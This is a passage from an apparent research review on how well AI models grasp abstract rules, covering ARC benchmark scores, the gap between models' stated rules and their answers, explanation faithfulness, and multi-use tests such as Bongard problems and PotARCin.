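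### Current scores on the ARC benchmarks

The table lists recent high scores. The February 2026 scores come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's competition.

| Benchmark | System | Score | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | over 96% | Public leaderboard, February |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | Public leaderboard, February |
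| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Public leaderboard, February |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, by Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% | Private competition tasks, December |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard software, December |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard software, December |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Software adapted to the developer's system, December |

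Fields Model's score on ARC-AGI-2 is the hardest to attribute to stored answers, because the tasks were private and the winning systems can run without an internet connection. But keeping the tasks private does not rule out practice on generated puzzles, so the increase from the previous year's winning score of 24% could come from better reasoning, more thorough practice or both.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not directly comparable with the others. Its games come without stated rules or goals, and the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people new to the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's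 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

When announcing a competition prize, ARC Prize wrote that players cannot memorise these games because some of them are hidden. That is reasonable for the answers to particular games, but developers could generate similar games for practice, and the Foundation itself made the same argument about ARC-AGI-2. The July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. It may have benefited from exposure to the public games, or they may be easier.

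The software around the model can have a much larger effect. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted software also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Memorised games cannot explain this difference, because the model had the same training in both cases. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6. A researcher who compared a model's scores on old puzzles and on these games could therefore mistake a limitation of the software for evidence that the model had memorised the old puzzles.

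A game also produces a record of moves, which can provide evidence that a single output grid can't. Someone new to a game usually has to try the controls to find out what they do. If a model repeatedly makes the right opening moves when nothing on the screen indicates them, it has probably seen that game or a very similar one. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The number of actions alone does not show whether the model explored efficiently or was already familiar with such games.

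## Comparing the stated rule with the answer

Researchers can also ask a solver to state its rule and compare that rule with the intended one. Beger and colleagues did this with ConceptARC, whose puzzles are simpler than ARC's. They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer each of its 480 queries with an output grid and a rule in plain English. All three models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the best current ones.

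### How the study worked

The models saw each puzzle either as text or as images of the coloured grids. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, whose participants saw only images and drew their answers in an editor. Participants had three attempts at each query, but Beger and colleagues counted only the first. Participants described their rule only after getting the answer right, so there are no human rules for wrong answers.

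The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the models at a medium setting for reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

By accuracy alone, o3 did slightly better on text than people did on images. Some of the models' errors were only in formatting, such as extra brackets around the rows. Accepting such grids would raise Claude's score on text without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%. One puzzle had a misplaced cell in one of its examples, but leaving it out changes no score by more than half a percentage point.

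The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it captured the designer's concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. A "correct" rule can still lead to a wrong answer to the query.

### The rules behind the text answers

When the models had text and Python, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

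The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human figure to 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people often describe a good rule badly, but the true gap could be smaller than the headline gap of 20 points.

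How often each kind of rule led to a correct answer can also be calculated from the published percentages. The table gives these rates for text with Python.

| Model | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 23 of 147 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |

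A correct answer from o3 is weak evidence that it found the intended rule, because a correct answer is only about 1.7 times as likely under the intended rule as under an unintended one (0.96 against 0.55). A wrong answer is stronger evidence of an unintended rule, under which it is about 11 times as likely. o3 sometimes answered correctly even when its stated rule was incorrect. The stated rule may fail on one of the examples but work on the query, or o3 may have used a different rule from the one it stated.

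The table also shows that o3 and Claude stated the intended rule about equally often, in 275 and 276 cases, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. Claude more often stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong or badly formatted grid, while o3 got many more correct answers with unintended rules. The results were similar in a smaller test without Python, in which the researchers ran 48 of the queries three times. In that test, o3 stated the intended rule in 59.9% of its responses and Claude in 59.0%, with accuracies of 74.3% and 61.1%. A ranking by accuracy can therefore differ from a ranking by how often models find the intended rule.

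### How unintended rules succeed and fail

Claude's rule for finding the middle colour of a row returns the second smallest of the least frequent values. In the row 2, 5, 8, each value occurs once, so the rule returns 5, which is also the middle value. If the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle value is 2, but the rule still returns 5.

Gemini's rule for removing the top and bottom objects instead sorts the objects by size, breaks ties by colour number, and removes the first two. Suppose three objects have four cells each, and their colours from top to bottom are 2, 5 and 3. The rule sorts them by colour number and correctly removes the objects with colours 2 and 3. If the middle object's colour changes from 5 to 1, the rule removes the top and middle objects instead.

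Other unintended rules come closer to the concept. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one with the lowest density, defined as the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the bottom one. If a strip covers the middle row of a rectangle three cells high and four wide, eight of its twelve cells remain visible, and its density falls from 1 to 0.67. But a plus sign that fills five cells of a three-by-three square has a density of 0.56 even when nothing covers it, so Claude's rule would place it at the bottom even if it lay on top of the rectangle.

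In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touched a background area connected to the edge of the grid. Connection to the edge is a reasonable definition of "outside", but the rule differs from removing whole objects that lie outside a shape. Given a solid three-by-three magenta block outside the shape, it would delete the eight outer cells and leave the centre cell, which touches only other magenta cells.

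The "unintended" category therefore includes both rules that depend on how the colours happen to be numbered and rules that approximate the concept well enough to be useful. The share of unintended rules does not show how badly a model would do on new puzzles, because some of these rules would fail much sooner than others.

### When accuracy understates what a model has found

With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they gave the correct answer. The table shows both as percentages of all 480 queries, for the runs with Python.

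| Model | Correct answer | Intended rule | Intended rule and correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 | 4.6 |

Gemini stated the intended rule for 113 queries but answered only 22 of those correctly. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, misplaced an object slightly or confused colours. Among the responses they could assess, Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

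Under exact-match scoring, one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, so small error rates can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a model has the right rule every time and fills in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid correctly with a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, its accuracy would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the queries when they were given as text but only 40% when they were given as images. Misreading the examples therefore probably kept it from finding some rules, as well as causing errors in the final drawing. The rule score is a better measure than accuracy of whether a model found the concept, but it still understates what the model could infer from examples it had read correctly.

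### How reliable the rule labels are

Sorting rules by hand requires judgement, so four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules to test the labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. This agreement is respectable, but a difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the labelling. The gap between o3 and people is harder to attribute to labelling, because the annotators would have had to judge models' rules more harshly than people's. Hiding the source of each rule would guard against such a bias, though phrases such as "non-zero cells" would often reveal that a model wrote the rule.

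The models' stated rules also varied from run to run. In the test with three runs of 48 queries, a model's rule received the same label all three times for only 54% to 56% of the queries. Any two runs agreed on the label 66% to 71% of the time. For o3, two runs agreed 68% of the time, compared with about 47% if each label had been drawn at random from the model's overall mix. The query therefore influences the kind of rule that o3 states but does not determine it. Some of the variation may also come from the annotators, who might label two similar rules differently.

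The overall percentages changed little between runs, so the study supports claims about how often a model states unintended rules much more strongly than claims about how it solves a particular puzzle. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 queries (86%), compared with 57% in the run with Python. At least one person stated it for 476 queries, but this comparison favours people because it pools many individuals.

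### Whether people would take the same shortcuts

One objection is that the models received numbers while people saw pictures. Someone who saw only rows of digits might also notice that the second-smallest number was always the answer. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging a different claim, that high scores on the text version show humanlike abstraction.

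That reply is sound about o3's score. If o3 gets the right answer by ranking colour codes, its score overstates its grasp of the concept, regardless of what people would do with the same digits. But the objection still weakens the comparison with people, because the gap between 27% and 7% could reflect a difference between digits and pictures as well as one between models and people.

The study's results for o3 are relevant here because o3 solved the puzzles in both forms. The table counts every o3 rule that fitted the examples, whether or not the answer was correct, and gives the share that were unintended. The counts come from the published percentages.

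| Input to o3 | Python | Rules that fitted the examples | Share unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 398 | 34% |
| Text | Yes | 412 | 33% |
| Images | No | 174 | 16% |
| Images | Yes | 281 | 32% |

Without Python, the unintended share was half as large for images as for text. With Python, it was about the same for both, perhaps because o3 used code to turn the images back into numbers. This suggests that working with numbers encourages unintended rules, which supports the objection. The drop in GPT-5.2's accuracy when symbols replaced the digits fits this explanation.

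The evidence is not conclusive, because o3 found far fewer rules from images without Python, and the ones it did find may have come from easier puzzles with fewer rival rules. A fairer test would compare the four conditions only on puzzles where o3 found a fitting rule in all four. A more direct test would be to give people the number grids and ask for their rules, including when their answers are wrong.

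### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model's stated rule might differ from the one it uses. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* gives the example of a model whose stated rule separates spirals from other shapes but whose answers rely on a spurious cue. To check for such mismatches, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the model's own output grid. They judged that the two matched in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess.

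If a model states the intended rule and gives the correct grid, the two will match even if the model didn't use the rule to find the answer. It could have remembered the grid and added a plausible rule. A match is much stronger evidence that the model used its stated rule when the rule is unusual and the grid is wrong in exactly the way it predicts, because another method would be unlikely to produce the same mistake. The overall match rate combines both situations, so a separate rate for wrong answers would be more informative.

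The check also seems to have been lenient about perceptual errors. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid for 94 queries, about a fifth of the total, yet its match rate was 97%. The annotators must have counted many of these grids as attempts to follow the rule, which is reasonable when an object is one cell out of place.

A stricter test asks whether the stated rule helps to predict what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions about health, business and moral dilemmas. A second model saw one of the first model's answers and predicted its answer to a similar question, once without its explanation and once with it. They measured the benefit as:

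(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, if the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the benefit is 30%. The measured benefits ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

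For each model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, and its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

The same method would suit grid puzzles. An observer who knew Gemini's rule about size and colour numbers could predict that recolouring the middle object would change the answer, while one who saw only a correct grid would expect no change. But Mayne and colleagues' results may not carry over, since a yes-or-no decision about a patient is very different from a grid that has to follow a rule exactly.

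Larger models may not give more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size among Alibaba's Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among the proprietary models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a different measure, whether the changes a model proposed to a text reversed its own answer, and reports a gain of 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

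*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether existing tests can measure faithfulness, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A recolouring test would therefore also need reruns of the unchanged puzzle.

### Knowing a rule, stating it and applying it

A model can apply its own rule badly, so a mismatch between the stated rule and the grid does not necessarily mean that the stated rule is false. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) found that language models applied their own rules to new examples less accurately than a conventional program did. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a simple procedure for checking whether every number in a sequence was positive. The procedure improved the model's accuracy on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed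 on longer ones.

Models can also fail to state a rule that they can recognise. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol on generated Bongard problems that combined two or more conditions. The model chose the right rule from a list for 84.1% of the problems but stated it correctly for only 5.3%. The list makes the task easier, since a model can rule out options without having found the rule. When GPT-6-Sol was given the rules and asked to write programs that drew new examples, 83.4% of the scenes followed the rules. It could therefore use most of these rules once it had them, which asking only for a description would not have shown.

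Success without a stated rule has other explanations too. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), the correlation between stating the rules well and playing efficiently was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. Some models may have succeeded by copying moves from examples they had seen. A missing or wrong rule therefore shows that the explanation failed, but further tests are needed to show whether the model also lacked the rule.

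### What an executable program adds

If a solver writes its rule as a program and a computer runs it to produce the answer, we know which rule produced that answer. Anyone can also run the program on the examples, which is more reliable than judging by eye whether a loosely worded rule fits them.

A program can still implement an unintended rule. *Automatic Programming* (2024) gives the example of two programs, one that adds a number to itself and one that multiplies it by itself. Both turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4, but the first turns 3 into 6 and the second turns it into 9. Xu and colleagues also found that some programs ran without errors but implemented only part of a rule. They caught these cases by running every program with five random seeds and automatically checking the resulting scenes.

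Most models answer grid puzzles directly, without writing a program for the rule, and most people cannot write one. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, therefore worked backwards from wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They started with a program for the intended rule and had a language model change up to eight lines. They kept the altered program if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two differing cells in larger grids. After near misses and copied grids were excluded, this method reproduced 49% of people's remaining wrong answers and between 51% and 63% of those from two open models.

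In one puzzle, the intended rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third, so people who gave this answer may have stopped checking too early.

Such rules were common among people, but rules that fitted every example were rare. About 21% of the human errors the method reproduced came from programs that fitted some of the examples, and only 1.7% from programs that fitted all. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B were 40% and 6.7% on the puzzles that both people and models sometimes got wrong. By contrast, in the ConceptARC study's run with Python, 52% of o3's wrong text answers came with an unintended rule that fitted all the examples.

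The two studies used different puzzles and models, which could explain much of this difference. The method of LeGris and colleagues is also biased, because it can replace or remove lines of the intended program but cannot add any. It may therefore miss elaborate rules like the ones that rank objects by size and colour number. It found no matching program for about half of the wrong answers.

Even a perfect match does not identify the rule, because different programs can produce the same grid. For example, if a solver should draw a solid square in a new colour but leaves the centre unchanged, it may have recoloured only the background or skipped the step that fills the interior. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two programs for each wrong answer that they could reproduce. They also tested the method on 148 errors that they had created from known programs. Changing up to three lines,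 it found a matching program for all but one, but it recovered the original only about two-thirds of the time.

A stronger test would check whether the program predicts the model's direct answers. A researcher could ask a model for both a direct answer and a program, then compare the two on new queries where the program and the intended rule give different outputs. For example, if Gemini wrote its rule about size and colour numbers as a program, the researcher could recolour the middle object so that the program removes it. If Gemini's direct answer also removed the middle object, that would be good evidence that it was using the stated rule. If it removed the top and bottom objects, the program would be a poor account of how Gemini had solved the puzzle, and Gemini might understand the concept better than its stated rule suggests.

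## Asking for other uses of the same rule

A solver that has worked out a rule can normally use it in several ways. Someone who has solved Problem 7 can state the rule, sort new figures, draw another tall one and correct a figure placed on the wrong side. Researchers can therefore ask a model to use one rule in several ways and check whether it succeeds at the others when it succeeds at one.

### Potemkin understanding

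Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions are enough to show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

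Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation *f* of a concept as a function that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and they call the correct interpretation *f\**. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. The same questions are a valid test for models if models can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. If a model answers the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept, they say it has potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

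Suppose people misread Problem 7 in only two ways, by putting large figures or thick-lined figures on the "tall" side. A small, tall figure with thin lines is then a keystone, because only people with the right rule place it correctly. But a model might go by whether a figure reaches the top quarter of the drawing. If the small figure is near the top, the model also places it correctly, despite using the wrong rule. A keystone serves as a conflict item for every mistake that people make, but it does not guard against other mistakes.

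Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they got about 28% of yes-or-no classifications wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

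A model might fail in this way because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or because its answers do not follow any one idea. To tell these apart, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example and then, in a new conversation, judge whether it was an example. The judgement did not match what the model had been asked to produce in about 11% of cases on average across nine models, with 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, so this inconsistency was far from universal even then.

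The argument also depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept will succeed at the other tasks, but some students can recite a definition and still misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues support the assumption with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to people.

### Whether models make human mistakes

LeGris and colleagues provide some evidence on the central condition. They reconstructed the wrong answers that people and models gave to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as altered programs. In both groups, the most common error was applying the right kind of operation using the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its rarity. The altered programs also tended to be simpler than the intended ones.

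They then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations the programs had gained or lost. For the two model configurations that were more accurate than people, the classifiers ranked a random model error as more model-like than a random human error only 57% to 63% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. For the two less accurate configurations, they did so 68% to 77% of the time. The test covered 56 puzzles and used coarse descriptions of the programs, so it could have missed real differences. It also left out about half of the errors because the method could not reproduce them, and these may include the strangest ones.

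However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Their success rates on each puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. A puzzle that reveals most human misunderstandings may therefore reveal few of a model's, even if the mistakes look alike.

### Bongard's problems in several formats

In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025 on Bongard's hundred original problems. The models had to state the rule, choose it from a list, sort the drawings by a rule the researchers supplied, and propose 20 possible rules. The table shows how many problems three of the models solved in each format.

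| Task | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | 43 | 31 | 25 |
| Choose the rule from 100 options | 57 | 37 | 23 |
| Choose the rule from 10 options | 91 | 80 | 68 |
| Sort all twelve drawings by the given rule | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Include the rule among 20 proposals | 72 | 52 | 53 |

Guessing among ten options would get ten problems right, so it explains little of o1's score of 91, but eliminating wrong options could explain much more. Qwen2-VL, another of the models, chose correctly on 11 problems with 100 options and on 66 with ten. The right rule was on both lists, so most of Qwen2-VL's improvement came from having fewer plausible wrong rules to reject. If a problem shows spirals and only one of the ten options mentions spirals, a model can choose that option without knowing how the two sides differ.

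Problem 16 may be such a case. Its rule is that the spirals on one side turn clockwise and those on the other turn anticlockwise. o1 chose this rule from the 100 options in all three attempts, but it never stated the rule unaided. When asked which way each spiral turned, it sorted only six of the twelve drawings correctly. GPT-4o also got six right, by calling every spiral clockwise.

The pattern was reversed in Problem 8, where the shapes are on the right in one side's drawings and on the left in the other's. o1 and GPT-4o sorted all twelve drawings correctly once they had the rule. But none of the eight models ever stated it or included it among 20 proposals, although 18 of 20 people found it. The models could clearly detect and apply the distinction, but they did not come up with it as a possible rule.

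The models often stated a problem's rule correctly but failed to sort the drawings by it. A problem counted as solved if the model stated the rule in at least two of three attempts. By this measure, o1 failed to sort the drawings in 28 of the 44 problems it solved, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20 of 31, and GPT-4o in 13 of 24. Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models inferred a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it against each one. Memorisation would produce the same pattern, because a model that recalls a published solution can state it without seeing the drawings well. The researchers acknowledge that the problems may have been in the training data.

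The standard for sorting was also strict, because a model failed a problem if it misjudged even one of the twelve drawings. In Problem 19, which contrasts shapes with horizontal and vertical "necks", o1 stated the rule in two of three attempts and sorted ten of the twelve drawings correctly. This counts as a failure, but it is weak evidence that o1 had no grasp of the rule. The models also saw each drawing on its own, which makes a rule such as "large" versus "small" harder to apply.

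*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* tested models that had both the rule and ten labelled drawings for comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 97.2% of drawings correctly in problems about size but only 74.4% in problems about spatial relations. When it could also write programs to measure the drawings, its accuracy on spatial relations rose to 81.5%. Since the model already had the rule, its remaining errors must have come from reading the drawings or applying the rule to them.

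A newer model, GPT-6-Sol, shows a smaller gap of this kind. On the familiar rules in Xu and colleagues' generated problems, it explained the rule correctly in 21.3% of cases, and it both explained the rule and chose it from a list in 16.2% of all cases. So it chose the wrong option in about a quarter of the problems it explained correctly. Grading errors alone could account for this difference of five percentage points, because a small language model graded the explanations and disagreed with human graders on 6% of a sample.

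### Five uses of a grid rule

In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell, who had also worked on the ConceptARC study, extended the method of Mancoridis and colleagues to ARC puzzles. Each puzzle comes with two programs, a generator that produces new input-output pairs that follow the rule and a verifier that applies the rule to any input. The verifier makes it possible to score answers automatically even when there are many right answers.

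The last column of the table shows the five uses applied to the ConceptARC puzzle with the grey dividing line. In that puzzle, the output keeps both halves if they match and only the left half if they differ.

| Use | What the model must do | How it passes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program for the rule | The program gives the right output for the examples, the original query and about 300 generated inputs | A program that compares the halves |
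| Classification | Judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule | All five judgements are right | Reject a pair that keeps two different halves |
| Generation | Invent a new pair | The verifier turns the invented input into the invented output | Draw two matching halves and keep both |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | The verifier accepts the repaired pair, and no more than 70% of the cells in either grid have changed | Delete the right half from the output |
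| Inversion | Find an input for a given output | The verifier turns the proposed input into that output | Add a grey line and a different right half |

Some of these tests demand more than others. A program has to work on hundreds of grids, while inversion needs only one suitable input, and in the grey-line puzzle almost any different right half will work. Beger and colleagues note that in generation and inversion, where many answers are valid, models often gave the simplest one.

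They tested five models from early 2026 twice on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, mostly at low reasoning effort, with a separate conversation for each use. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column is the product of the scores for the five uses.

| Model | Output grid | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
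| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

The models produced the right output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but succeeded at all five uses of the rule for only 21% to 58%. They also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi had the lowest output score, but it succeeded at all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

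The scores in the individual columns are evidence against memorisation of the published output grids. If the models had mainly stored those grids, they should have done much worse on newly generated pairs, but GPT-5.4 scored about the same on editing and inversion as on the output grid. It could still have benefited from remembering rules, since solution programs for these puzzles are public.

To reduce that possibility, Beger and colleagues made 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC. Output accuracy fell to between 17% and 64%, and success at all five uses fell to between 1% and 8%. The best result, Claude's 8%, was eight successes in 100 attempts. Either memorisation of the older puzzles or the new ones being harder could explain the fall. The researchers estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, but they base this only on informal trials, usually with two or three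 team members attempting each puzzle.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Requiring five successes lowers a score even when a model's understanding is sound. If a model succeeds at each use 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it succeeds at all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The product column in the table shows the same calculation for the actual scores. Every model scored higher than its product, so its failures tended to fall on the same puzzles. This would happen if some puzzles were harder than others.

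At the opposite extreme, if one thing, such as having the rule, decided every result, a model would pass or fail all five uses together, and its joint score could be as high as its lowest individual score. For GPT-5.4, that ceiling is 73.6% and the product is 34.0%. Its actual joint score of 46.6% is about a third of the way from the product to the ceiling. The other models' scores are between a fifth and a half of the way up. Much of the failure is therefore specific to a particular use or attempt.

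Beger and colleagues tried to separate these two sources by keeping the number of attempts the same. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and repeated each test ten times. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with an average of 20.2% when a single use was tried five times. The difference is 5.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5). They conclude that testing several uses reveals more than repeating one.

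That conclusion is fair, but the control also shows that repetition alone exposes most of these failures. Without the generation task, the advantage nearly disappears, at 15.0% against 14.4%. But the researchers had selected puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every use, so the control could not detect a use that it always fails on a given puzzle, and such failures could contribute more than the control shows.

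A related experiment gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions on each of the same 20 puzzles. The model passed 70% of the sets on average. It passed all ten on five puzzles and failed at least one on the other 15. If it had an independent 70% chance of passing each set on every puzzle, it would be expected to pass all ten on fewer than one puzzle in 30. Its rule use was therefore stable on some puzzles and fragile on others.

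### Wrong answers from a model with the right program

The definition task produces a program, so Beger and colleagues could compare a model's other answers with its own rule. They looked only at programs that worked on the puzzle's published examples and query. On ARC-AGI-1, correct answers to other tasks agreed with the program 99.1% of the time, but incorrect answers agreed only 21.1% of the time. On P-ARC, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%. The researchers interpret this as a potemkin-like failure, in which models contradict a rule they have stated correctly.

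Part of this result follows from the design of the comparison. A program that is right about every grid must disagree with every wrong answer, whatever the reason for the mistake. A program can agree with a wrong answer only where the program or the verifier is wrong. The 21.1% therefore does not measure how often models ignore their own rules.

A more informative measure is how often models with a working program made mistakes elsewhere. The following error rates, in per cent, combine the published counts for the five models.

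| Other use | ARC-AGI-1 | P-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (each pair) | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Generation | 16.0 | 39.8 |
| Inversion | 10.1 | 30.5 |

These rates show a gap between having a correct program and using the rule, especially on new puzzles. But the gap is much smaller than the 21.1% suggests, and on ARC-AGI-1 most answers were right.

The average of 21.1% also combines very different rates. Wrong classifications agreed with the model's own program about 5% of the time, wrongly generated pairs 37% and wrong inversions 52%. The inversion rate was 65% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for Gemini. When a wrong inversion agreed with the program, the program would turn the proposed input into the required output, but the official verifier would not. This looks like a model consistently applying one slightly wrong rule, but the model could also have proposed an unusual input for which the puzzle's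 examples do not determine the output.

### A missing rule or a separate difficulty

Each of the five uses began with a new conversation, so a model had to infer the rule again without seeing the program it had written. It may have found the rule in one conversation and missed it in another. Two runs of o3 on the same ConceptARC puzzle often produced rules that were hand-sorted into different kinds. In *PotARCin*, GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were common to both runs.

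One way to test whether a model lacks the rule is to give it the rule. Xu and colleagues trained a small model called UniLIP to infer rules from Bongard-style drawings and to write programs that draw new scenes. When they gave it the correct description of a familiar rule, 79.4% of its scenes followed that rule. When it had to use its own description, 38.7% did. About two-thirds of the failures with its own descriptions therefore came from a wrong or badly worded rule, and the rest came from trouble turning a good description into a program.

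Their training experiments show how separate these abilities can be. Training only on writing programs raised the share of UniLIP's scenes that followed a familiar rule from 2.9% to 68.8%, but its accuracy at choosing rules from a list fell from 64.1% to 61.5%. Training only on recognising and explaining rules left the share of rule-following scenes at 2.9%. UniLIP initially failed to draw the scenes largely because it hadn't learned the required drawing commands, which are unrelated to understanding "taller than wide".

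A model can also fail because of a flaw in the test. In one ARC puzzle with three-by-three grids, the position of a grey cell in each row determines the row's colour. An older generator extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The extended rule fits the examples, but a solver has little reason to infer it. When Beger and colleagues scored the models' programs on that generator's puzzles, accuracy fell to roughly 3%. They therefore used a different generator that stays closer to the original examples.

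Classification has a similar weakness, because a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that fits the examples. The models accepted wrong answers made by people more often than other wrong answers. On P-ARC, GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these but none of the 64 wrong answers from altered verifiers. Some of the human answers may follow a reasonable alternative rule, but probably few do, since LeGris and colleagues rarely found such rules behind human errors.

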